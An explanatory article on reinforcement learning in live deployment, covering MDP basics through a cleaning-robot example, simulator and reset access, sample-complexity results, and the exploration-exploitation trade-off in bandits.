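# Reinforcement learning in live use, without a simulator or known dynamics

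## Training first and learning on the job

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Everything outside the agent's direct control is called the environment. Most agents learn before deployment through sandboxed training, usually in a simulator, where a crash or a wasted hour does no harm. Some agents can't get enough sandboxed training, or any at all, and must learn in the environment where their performance already counts, which is called live learning.

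### The vocabulary, with a cleaning robot

Take a robot that cleans a flat. To keep the example small, suppose its battery has only two levels, high and low. On a high battery the robot cleans. On a low battery it has a choice: clean another room, or drive back to its dock and recharge. A cleaned room earns a reward of 1 and a trip to the dock earns 0. If the battery dies in the middle of the floor, someone has to carry the robot home and recharge it, and the reward is −3. (The example adapts a can-collecting robot from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook.)

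The battery level is the state, and cleaning and docking are the actions. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, and the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. Suppose that cleaning on a high battery is equally likely to leave it high or low. Cleaning on a low battery leaves it low with probability $\beta$ and otherwise drains it completely. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described. If an old battery drains faster than a new one, the state should include the battery's age.

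A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The robot can choose between two simple policies: dock whenever the battery is low, or always keep cleaning.

To compare them one needs a single number for a long stream of rewards. A robot that works for years could collect an infinite total, so the usual practice is to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

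$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect of discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to assuming that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ amounts to looking about ten steps ahead.

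The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there. It obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\big]$$

For the policy of docking when low, with $\gamma = 0.9$, this comes to two lines:

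$$v(\text{high}) = 1 + 0.9\,[0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low})], \qquad v(\text{low}) = 0.9\,v(\text{high})$$

The solution is 6.90 for a high battery and 6.21 for a low one. The value of always cleaning depends on $\beta$, the probability that a low battery lasts through another room. If $\beta$ is 0.9, always cleaning is worth 6.56 from the low state, so the robot should keep cleaning. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the value drops to −1. The two policies have equal value when $\beta$ is about 0.89.

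### Planning and learning

Given $\beta$, the better policy can be found by calculation alone, which is called planning. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes planning from reinforcement learning by its input. A planner receives the full model of the environment, so it has no uncertainty about transitions or rewards. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) describes planning with a known model as a purely computational problem, not a statistical one.

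An MDP can be hard to solve even when its dynamics are fully known. The work of solving it grows manageably with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things a state has to describe. Twenty rooms that are each clean or dirty make about a million states. Sutton and Barto compare this to a Rubik's cube, which a person may understand completely and still be unable to solve.

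If the robot doesn't know $\beta$, it has to estimate it from data, which it can get only by cleaning on a low battery. A hundred tries would pin $\beta$ down to within about ten percentage points. If the true value is 0.5, those tries would include around fifty rescues and give a total reward of −100. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a home someone would have to carry the stranded robot across the room fifty times. A sensible robot would give up well before the hundredth try, but it has to decide when to stop on incomplete evidence. If $\beta$ is really 0.95 and the early tries were unlucky, a robot that stops trying will permanently dock too often.

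The classical way round this is to separate the jobs in time. Steven LaValle (2020), in *The general framework*, lays out three phases. In the learning phase the machine visits states, tries actions and gathers statistics until it has estimates of the transition probabilities. In the planning phase an algorithm computes a policy from them. In the execution phase the machine carries the policy out. Reinforcement learning rolls the three into one, and ideally, LaValle writes, the machine would be connected to a physical environment while it does so. In nearly all implementations it is connected to a simulator instead. The designer of the simulator knows the transition probabilities, and the learning algorithm just isn't told them. So even most of the work that looks like learning on the job takes place somewhere that isn't the job. (Simulators come in several strengths, which matter a good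 deal for what an agent can learn from them.)

### A racing game and a health app

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent, is the most successful example of separating training from use. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it inside the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, typically on 10 to 20 consoles, each running up to 20 cars at once. The reward was progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and colliding with other cars. The agent could complete the circuit within hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the reference data. It then trained for at least nine more days, passing 45,000 hours of driving, to cut its lap times by tenths of a second. When a car lost control during an evaluation, the system recorded the situation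 just before and used it as a starting point for further practice.

Before the race, the team saved policies at regular intervals during training, raced them against other AI agents, and ran the survivors through a set of test scenarios. A committee then chose the finalists, which drove against human test drivers. The policies that raced were fixed controllers, with no further updates during the event (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). In July 2021 the agents lost the team event to four top human drivers by 70 points to 86. The engineers used what they learned from the defeat to improve the training regime, enlarge the network, adjust the rewards and find better practice opponents. The retrained agents won the October rematch 104 to 52.

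Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix". Their examples range from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, to the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. They think the habit has been bad for the field and that agents which still receive a reward signal after deployment should keep learning from it. They grant that some problems don't need this; a checkers program that has provably solved the game has nothing left to learn. The racing agent also had the advantage of competing in the same game it trained in, so the physics matched exactly and only the human opponents were new.

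A health app on a phone has almost none of this. HeartSteps is a series of trials of an app that encourages people to walk more. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents a learning algorithm designed for the second version, which enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure for 90 days. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion to be active. The state includes the person's location, the temperature, recent step counts and a running measure of how many prompts the person has lately received. The reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes.

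At five decisions a day for 90 days, the app makes at most 450 decisions per person. Gran Turismo Sophy acted ten times a second, so it made about 1.6 billion decisions in 45,000 hours of driving. Each of the app's decisions also affects a real person. Liao and colleagues explain that a prompt tends to help at once, but prompts also wear people out, and users who lose interest disengage quickly. The app cannot return to an earlier moment to test what would have happened without a prompt.

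Even the practice phases of such a system involve real people. *Did we personalize?* (2023) analyses the HeartSteps trial, in which 91 users received suggestions at fixed probabilities for a week before the learning algorithm took over. Liao and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulation, but they built the simulation from an earlier trial in which 37 adults received randomised prompts for 42 days.

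### Two ways to score a learner

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives two ways to grade an agent that learns without a separate training environment, and most of what follows about live learning depends on the difference between them. In the paper's setup, the environment starts once and is never reset. At each time $t$, the learning algorithm $\mathbb{A}$ takes everything the agent has experienced so far and produces an action $a_t$, which the agent performs, and a policy $\pi_t$, which is its current best guess at how to behave. The agent may take an action that $\pi_t$ would not, for example when a robot judges docking best but keeps cleaning to test that judgment.

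In the deployment setting, the grade depends on the policy the agent would hand over. Let $J_D(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of running policy $\pi$ from a fresh start, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. The score adds up the shortfall of each policy offered along the way:

$$\mathbb{D}(\mathbb{A}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(J_D(\pi^*) - J_D(\pi_t)\big)$$

Lower scores are better, and an algorithm that reaches a good policy sooner scores lower. The test runs are hypothetical in that the agent never learns from them. The formula does not count any damage the agent does while practising.

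In the continuing setting there is no hand-over. The grade is the average reward that the agent actually collects:

$$\mathbb{C}(\mathbb{A}) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

A higher score is better here, and it doesn't involve $\pi_t$. Sharma and colleagues explain that, for a home-cleaning robot, the deployment score measures whether it can clean a messy home, and the continuing score measures whether the home stays clean.

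In the limit, any finite run of early losses averages out to zero, so a robot that makes a mess for a year and then cleans perfectly forever gets a perfect score. In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues used the average over a fixed number of training steps, which counts the first year and is surely closer to what the owner cares about. A related measure, regret, is the total loss relative to the best policy.

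An algorithm can do very well on one score and badly on the other because practicing a task often requires undoing it. To practice closing a door, a robot has to open it again. Sharma and colleagues compared four methods on simulated robot tasks where resets came only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. One was ordinary reinforcement learning with a small technical correction. The other three were built for learning without resets: forward-backward RL also learns to undo the task, R3L pushes the agent into unfamiliar situations between attempts, and VaPRL gives the agent a curriculum of starting points. In one task a gripper must bring a mug to a marked spot, and in another a robot arm must close a door. In both, the reward is 1 whenever the goal holds and 0 otherwise.

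| Method | Mug: final policy | Mug: average reward while learning | Door: final policy | Door: average reward while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 |
| Forward-backward RL | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 |

On the mug task, R3L ended with a nearly perfect policy but collected only about a twelfth of the reward that ordinary RL collected with a poor one. On the door task, ordinary RL never learned to close an open door in the test, yet it earned about as much reward over its lifetime as forward-backward RL, which closed the door every time. The gap between 0.373 and 0.329 is well within the noise of five runs. Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that under ordinary RL the agent has a strong incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, while the other methods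 make it leave and explore.

Some methods, however, do well on both lifetime reward and final policy. On the door task, VaPRL has the best lifetime reward and nearly the best final policy. R3L came first on both scores in two other tasks, one using a robot hand and a light bulb and the other a walking robot. An agent can make up for the reward it loses by exploring if what it finds is good enough and it has enough time left to use it.

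Gran Turismo Sophy is clearly an example of the deployment setting, because crashes during training did not count against it. HeartSteps mostly fits the continuing setting, because the people in the trial are the ones the app is meant to help.

### What "online" means

In "online reinforcement learning", "online" often means only that the learner gathers its own data by interacting, possibly with a simulator. In the standard online framework, as Mhammedi and colleagues define it, the learner runs policies for some number of episodes, observes what happens, and then produces a final policy $\widehat{\pi}$. The criterion is $\mathbb{E}[J(\pi^*) - J(\widehat{\pi})]$, the expected shortfall of that final policy alone, so rewards lost during the episodes do not count. Mhammedi and colleagues themselves study online learning in which the agent can jump back to earlier states, which is rarely possible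 in live use.

Other authors use "online" for the opposite situation. Gazi and colleagues reserve it for learning during deployment and describe Gran Turismo Sophy as trained "entirely offline in simulation", although it generated all its experience by driving. Behdin and colleagues also use online RL to mean learning from live users. One of their cases is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day and repeats a cycle of deployment, data collection and updating every hour and a half to two hours. Another is the ride-hailing company Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders. Because usage varies, a theorem about online RL may not cover how much an agent loses while it learns. That depends on whether the score includes the rewards earned during learning.

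### When nobody supplies the reward

All of this assumes that someone has written the reward function. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this takes human engineering, and that an agent could in principle learn the function from data. One way is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone it assumes is acting well under that function. The cleaning robot might watch its owner tidy up for a week and work out that shoes belong by the door and that the papers on the desk should stay put. Many reward functions will fit the same week of tidying, which is a problem even for an agent that knows the dynamics perfectly. Not knowing the dynamics adds a further problem. If the owner mops the kitchen and then stays out of it for an hour, she may dislike the kitchen or she may be waiting for the floor to dry, and a robot that doesn't know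 how water affects a floor can't tell which.

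## What known dynamics, simulators and resets each provide

How quickly an agent can learn the unknown dynamics of its environment, if at all, depends on how it can collect data. In the best case, the agent already has the full table of probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and the rewards, so it only has to plan.

A generative model is a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action. Each query returns one next state, drawn independently from $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$, and usually the reward. Because the learner gets samples rather than probabilities, it would need many queries to estimate how often a low battery lasts through another room. But it can query the low-battery state without first running a battery down.

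A local simulator gives less freedom. The learner begins in the environment's starting state and can return at any time to a state it has already visited, but it can't jump to one it has never visited. A learner that works in episodes can return only to a starting state set by the environment, and only after acting for a fixed number of steps $H$ (the horizon). The weakest form of access is one unbroken stream, where the environment starts once and each action continues from where the last one ended.

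Each of these forms of access can replace the weaker ones. A learner that knows the dynamics can draw its own samples, and one with a generative model can simulate an $H$-step episode with $H$ queries, as Li (2025) notes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. It is hard to replace a stronger form of access with a weaker one.

Live use rules out most of this list. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which actions have no real consequences. Its term for going back to a chosen state, or drawing several outcomes for the same state and action, is "simulator-exclusive actions". A deployed agent has one environment, which nobody can rewind. A person can carry a robot back to its starting place, but then the carrying is part of the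 environment, and it takes someone's time, as rescuing the stranded cleaning robot did.

Researchers don't always say which kind of access a result depends on. The Go-Explore algorithm achieved the best results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long, systematic exploration, by resetting the game to states it had already reached. Some researchers called this cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues think it would have been fair if the paper had stated that its goal was to solve the simulator. They have the same concern about running many copies of an environment at once. One fast algorithm, PQN, uses up to 1,024 copies, so an engineer who picks it for its speed may be disappointed when only one real environment is available.

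### A lock with 20 steps

One example is a lock that opens after 20 correct steps. Each step has a right button and a wrong button, and the wrong one leads to a dead end where no button does anything. Opening the lock earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The learner knows these rules but not which button is right at each step. It can see which step it has reached and whether it has hit the dead end.

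If the learner knows the dynamics, it needs no trials, because it can read the code from the transition table. With a generative model, it can query both buttons at each of the 20 steps, which takes 40 queries. One query per step is enough, though, because if one button is wrong, the other must be right. The learner can also query step 20 first, without having reached it.

With a local simulator, the learner presses a button. If that leads to the dead end, it goes back one step and presses the other. This takes at most 20 resets and 40 button presses.

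With episodes, each mistake sends the learner back to the start, but it also reveals one more digit of the code. A systematic learner repeats the part it knows and guesses the next step, so it knows the whole code after at most 20 failures and opens the lock by the 21st episode. If every first guess is wrong, this takes 230 button presses. On average, half the guesses are right and it takes 11 episodes. A learner with the same access that presses buttons at random and remembers nothing opens the lock with probability $2^{-20}$ in each episode, so it needs about a million episodes.

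In a single stream with no way back to the start, half of all learners are stuck after the first press. The probability of opening the lock is $2^{-20}$, and no algorithm can improve on this, because a learner can only find out that a button is wrong by pressing it and getting stuck permanently. If the dead end led back to the start, a learner would do as well in a single stream as in episodes.

### Small state spaces

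The learner can tell the lock's states apart and could list them all in a table. Such problems have a detailed theory of sample complexity, the number of interactions needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The usual measure is minimax sample complexity, the number of interactions the best algorithm needs on the hardest problem of a given size.

Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the answer for a generative model, up to logarithmic factors, as

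$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes the task four times as expensive, and moving $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a thousand times as expensive. A very plain algorithm achieves this, apart from a small random adjustment to the rewards that helps the proof. It draws the same number of samples for every state and action, writes down how often each next state came up, and plans as if those frequencies were the true probabilities.

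A learner can estimate a policy's value well even when its estimates of the transition probabilities are poor. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that with $S$ states, the transition table for one fixed policy has about $S^2$ entries, while the number of samples needed to estimate the policy's value grows only in proportion to $S$. The learner needs the average value of the next state, which is much easier to estimate than each separate probability. So not knowing the dynamics is less of a handicap than the size of the table suggests.

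In episodic problems, theorists usually let the dynamics differ from one step to the next, which multiplies the number of things to learn by $H$. The best algorithms then need on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ individual transitions. Chi and colleagues note that a learner with a generative model could not improve on this order. So in a small state space, a learner that can only return to the start needs about as much data in the worst case as one with a simulator it can query at any state.

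The episode count follows from a bound on regret. If the total loss over $K$ episodes is about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, the average loss per episode is about $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$. A policy picked at random from those the learner used has the same expected loss, and setting that loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $K = SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$.

It may seem odd that being able to query any state is worth so little. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, use an idea from earlier work that explains a good part of it. Call a state ignorable if even the policy that tries hardest to get there succeeds with probability less than $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and a bad choice in any of them costs at most $H$. Acting badly in every ignorable state therefore loses at most

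$$SH \times \frac{\varepsilon}{SH^2} \times H = \varepsilon.$$

A generative model lets the learner study states that it could hardly ever reach otherwise, but those states hardly affect its score because they are so hard to reach.

Hopkins and colleagues studied a stricter task, replicable learning, in which an algorithm run twice on fresh data must produce exactly the same policy with high probability. With a generative model, this was known to take about $S^2A^2$ samples, while the best earlier method that learned from episodes took about $S^7A^7$. For 10 states and 2 actions, those leading terms are 400 and 1.28 billion. Their new algorithm learns from episodes and needs only about $S^2A$ samples when the horizon is short, so the gap came from the older methods and not from having to explore without a simulator.

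The choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice of access. Q-learning is a popular method that estimates the value of each action directly, without building a model. In its plain form, it provably needs on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ samples per state and action, even with a generative model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is a hundred times the optimal number.

All of this assumes that the learner can return to the start. Chen and colleagues describe the question as not fully solved for discounted problems without episodes. Sample complexity also doesn't account for the consequences of failures, and there can be 20 failures on the lock.

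### When no state comes up twice

A robot with a camera will never see exactly the same image twice, so a table of states is useless to it. It has to generalise, which in practice means choosing from a class of candidate functions, such as everything a particular neural network can represent. Without further assumptions this is hopeless at any scale. Li quotes a lower bound, which holds even with a generative model, of order

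$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ |\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of possible observations. The three terms correspond to three crude methods: press buttons at random and reuse the data for every policy, try each policy in turn, or fill in a table.

The lock becomes much harder to open if the learner sees a picture at each step instead of a step number, and the picture is always new. The learner then can't tell the right track from the dead end until the last step, when the lock opens or doesn't. Each failed episode rules out only one code, so the learner needs something like a million episodes instead of 21.

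Mhammedi and colleagues prove that a local simulator makes a large group of such problems learnable. They assume two things. One is that the learner has a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate value functions that includes the true one, $Q^\star(x,a)$, which gives the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. The other is low coverability. If $d_h^\pi(x,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, the coverability coefficient is

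$$C_{\mathsf{cov}} = \max_h\, \inf_{\mu_h}\, \sup_{\pi}\, \max_{x,a}\, \frac{d_h^\pi(x,a)}{\mu_h(x,a)}.$$

A small $C_{\mathsf{cov}}$ means that a single distribution $\mu_h$ covers everything any policy could do, to within a factor of $C_{\mathsf{cov}}$. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution. Under these two assumptions, the SimGolf algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best using about $H^5 C_{\mathsf{cov}}^2 \log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of possible observations does not appear in the formula.

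SimGolf starts with every candidate in $\mathcal{Q}$ and gradually strikes candidates off. In each round it takes the surviving candidate that promises the most reward, follows the policy that this candidate recommends, and checks all the candidates against what happened. The check uses the Bellman equation: a correct candidate $g$ should give the current state and action a value equal to the expected reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. A single transition supplies one noisy version of that target, $y = r + \max_{a'} g(x',a')$, and

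$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x,a)-y)^2\big] = \big(g(x,a)-\mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y).$$

The learner needs the first term on the right but measures the sum of the two. Say an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The correct candidate values the action at 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whichever state follows, so its measured squared error is always 0.25 even though its true error is zero. The noise also varies between candidates, because $y$ depends on the values that $g$ gives to the next states, so the learner can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every candidate's measured error.

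A second independent draw from the same state and action would fix this, because multiplying the two gaps, $(g-y_1)(g-y_2)$, gives the true squared error on average. Researchers therefore call this the double-sampling problem. If no state comes up twice, the learner never gets the second draw. A local simulator provides it by letting the learner go back and take the same action again. SimGolf does this $K$ times at each state along its path and averages the results. With $K = 100$, the correct candidate's measured error in the example drops from 0.25 to 0.0025 on average.

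Without resets, the known solutions need stronger assumptions. A typical one is Bellman completeness, which requires the class of candidate value functions to contain the Bellman update of every function in it. Adding functions to the class can break this condition, so using a bigger neural network doesn't guarantee it.

One consequence is that SimGolf can learn in exogenous block MDPs, where observations depend partly on things the agent can't affect. For example, if a robot is in a room with a television on, the images it sees depend on both its position and the programme, which it doesn't influence. Earlier episodic algorithms required the robot's movements to be deterministic or the image to split into separate parts. SimGolf requires neither, and the amount of data it needs depends on the number of positions the robot can be in, not on the number of things that could be on television.

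SimGolf uses data efficiently, but nobody knows a computationally efficient way to find the most promising surviving candidate. Mhammedi and colleagues offer a second algorithm, RVFS, which is practical to compute but needs stronger assumptions. It keeps a short list of states to return to and re-estimates their values whenever its current policy reaches states where the old estimates don't fit. Mhammedi and colleagues also only conjecture that episodes alone would be insufficient under SimGolf's assumptions. The evidence that resets are necessary is firmer for simpler classes. For instance, when $Q^\star$ is a linear function of known features, *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) reports that learning from episodes can take exponentially many samples, even if the best action always beats the others by a fixed margin.

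### Starting with only a list of policies

SimGolf relies on a class of value functions that contains the true one. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, ask what better access to the environment can do for a learner that has neither such a class nor an accurate class of models. The learner has only a list of policies, which may not include the best possible one, and aims to do about as well as the best policy on the list.

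Their first result is that, even with a generative model, this learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with $H$. This holds even though the coverability coefficient is only 2 and the list contains an improved version of every policy on it. The proof uses the lock with pictures, but with far more pictures of the dead end than of the right track. At each step after the first, $2^H$ pictures belong to the right track and $2^{2H}$ to the dead end. With 20 steps, that is about a million against a trillion, so a learner that queries a picture at random has roughly a one in a million chance of picking one from the right track. Following the lock from the beginning is no better, since the learner can't tell when it has gone wrong.

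This is consistent with the result for SimGolf. The number of samples SimGolf needs grows with $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$, and in this lock the learner would have to consider so many value functions that the logarithm of their number is exponential in $H$. Prior knowledge of what good values look like evidently helps more here than being able to query any state.

With $\mu$-resets, the learner can start an episode from a given distribution $\mu$ that is spread over the states at every step, so it sometimes starts on the right track. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this also fails, using a second lock with a decoy track. The decoy runs parallel to the right track but can't be reached from the start, and its final reward is reversed. From a random starting point, every sequence of buttons, even the correct one, therefore earns the reward exactly half the time. The learner gets no information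 from these starts, even though no policy on the list visits any state more than six times as often as $\mu$ does.

That proof depends on the list leaving out the optimal policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed is still exponential in $H$ when the list includes it. The natural strategy with $\mu$-resets is to learn the last step first and work backwards. Li's lock defeats this strategy by hiding a second code in its later half. Starting in the first half gives useful information only if the learner enters the entire rest of the code correctly, and starting in the second half gives none.

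A stronger condition on $\mu$ helps somewhat. Suppose that no action in any state leads to any next state with more than $C$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Li proves that the amount of data needed then grows exponentially in $\sqrt{H}$ rather than $H$. The algorithm still works backwards, but in blocks of $L$ steps. Learning one step at a time can multiply the error by $C$ at every step. Learning $L$ steps at once, by taking random actions within the block, multiplies the data needed by $A^L$ but lets the error grow only at the boundaries between the $H/L$ blocks. These two effects balance when $L$ is about $\sqrt{H}$. For a task of 100 steps, the exponent is then proportional to 10 rather than 100, which is a large reduction but still leaves the algorithm impractical for long tasks.

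Combining $\mu$-resets with a local simulator, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call hybrid resets, does work. On the lock with the decoy track, the learner can take a picture from the last step and try both buttons on it many times. One button always gives a reward on the right track, the other always does on the decoy, and rewards are random in the dead end. The learner can therefore sort the last step's pictures into groups, use those groups to sort the pictures from the step before, and so on back to the start.

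The algorithm uses this idea to build a small tabular MDP from sampled observations. This MDP predicts the value of every policy on the list to within $\varepsilon$, and the learner picks the policy with the highest predicted value. The number of samples is polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, the number of hidden states and the logarithm of the length of the list. The proof covers block MDPs, in which each observation belongs to exactly one of a small number of hidden states, and it needs the stronger condition on $\mu$. It also requires that someone supply starting points spread across the whole task and that the agent be able to replay any moment any number of times, which a deployed agent can almost never do.

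## Why counting reward during learning forces a trade-off

In live use, unlike in a count of samples, it matters what each failure costs. This creates a conflict that an agent with free practice doesn't face. The argument for the conflict has three premises:

1. Reward earned during learning counts.
2. The agent learns only about the actions it tries.
3. The most informative action is not always the one that looks best.

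If all three premises hold, an agent will sometimes have to choose between exploitation, taking an action it expects to yield high reward, and exploration, taking one it would learn more from. If any premise fails, the conflict can disappear.

The conflict is simplest in a bandit, a decision problem with $K$ options of unknown average reward and no state that carries over between choices. A choice affects only its own reward and what the learner knows afterwards, whereas in an MDP it would also change the state.

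Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of option $i$, and let $N_i(T)$ be the number of times the learner takes option $i$ in $T$ rounds. The expected regret, which is the total loss compared with taking the best option every time, is then

$$R_T = \sum_{i} \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

### A learner that never explores

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and option B does so with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. A greedy learner tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, A gives 0 on its first trial and B gives 1. The learner then takes B forever, because A's average stays at 0 and B's average can never fall all the way to 0. Over 10,000 rounds, it collects about 2,000 less reward on average than if it had always taken A.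 Since this happens to at least 15% of greedy learners, their expected regret is at least about 300, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A greedy learner corrects an overestimate because it keeps taking the overrated option and sees the average reward come down. It doesn't correct an underestimate, because it stops taking the option and so never collects the data that would show the mistake. The cleaning robot that stops trying on a low battery after a few unlucky attempts has the same problem.

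Some kinds of prior knowledge can stop a greedy learner from staying stuck on the worse option. Suppose it knew that one of two options, A and B, has an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. If it got stuck on B, it would see B's average settle near 0.5, conclude that A's must be 0.7, and switch. Knowing only that the averages differ by 0.2 would not help, since A's might then be 0.3. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition, called partial identifiability, under which a greedy learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Problems that meet this condition are easy, in that almost any other algorithm succeeds on them too.

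### What exploring costs

The next example has noisier rewards. Both options pay amounts that vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them pays 0.2 more on average. There are 10,000 rounds. The learner tries each option $n$ times and then commits to the one with the higher average. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $T = 10{,}000$, its regret is at most

$$n\Delta + T\Delta\, e^{-n\Delta^2/4}.$$

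The first term is the reward lost by trying the worse option $n$ times. The second accounts for the risk of committing to that option, which would lose up to $T\Delta = 2{,}000$ in reward. The bound is lowest at $n = 461$, where it is about 112, with 92 from exploring and 20 from the risk of a wrong choice.

This bound is rather pessimistic. For normally distributed rewards, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, give the exact regret,

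$$\Delta\left[n + (T-2n)\,\Phi\!\left(-\Delta\sqrt{n/2}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Their formula for the best $n$ gives 283 in this example.

| Trials of each option | Cost of exploring | Probability of a wrong final choice | Expected loss afterwards | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 16% | 314 | 324 |
| 100 | 20 | 8% | 154 | 174 |
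| 283 | 57 | 0.9% | 16 | 73 |
| 461 | 92 | 0.1% | 2 | 94 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 1 in 8 billion | 0 | 400 |

A learner that can try each option 2,000 times in a sandbox, where lost reward doesn't count, will almost certainly choose correctly, and its expected loss over the next 10,000 live rounds is less than a millionth of a unit of reward. In live use, the same trials would lose 400 units, more than five times the regret of the best plan. The live learner should therefore stop exploring much earlier and accept a 0.9% chance of settling on the wrong option.

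The best number of trials depends on the gap, which is usually unknown in practice. It is 23 for a gap of 1 and 1,163 for a gap of 0.05. A learner that always uses 283 trials will explore far too long when the gap is large and too briefly when it is small.

### The least a learner can lose

A cleverer algorithm can reduce these losses, but it can't remove them. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, it is

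$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\log T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{2}{\Delta_i}.$$

The theorem applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem of this kind. Some condition like this is necessary because an algorithm that always takes option A has no regret when A is best.

Suppose B is worse than A by $\Delta$ in one world and slightly better than A in a second, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. Data about A look the same in both, so only trials of B can distinguish them. After $N$ trials of B, the probability that data from the second world look like data from the first is roughly $e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$. A learner misled in this way would neglect B in the second world and lose an amount proportional to $T$. To keep its regret low there, it must reduce this probability to about $1/T$, which takes $N = 2\log T/\Delta^2$ trials.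 Each of these trials adds $\Delta$ to the regret in the first world, which gives the bound $2\log T/\Delta$.

The learner must therefore keep trying the option that looks worse, though less and less often. With a gap of 0.2, multiplying the number of rounds by ten adds about 23 to the bound. The formula describes long-run growth, so regret at a particular $T$ can be lower, especially if the learner has extra knowledge, such as the size of the gap.

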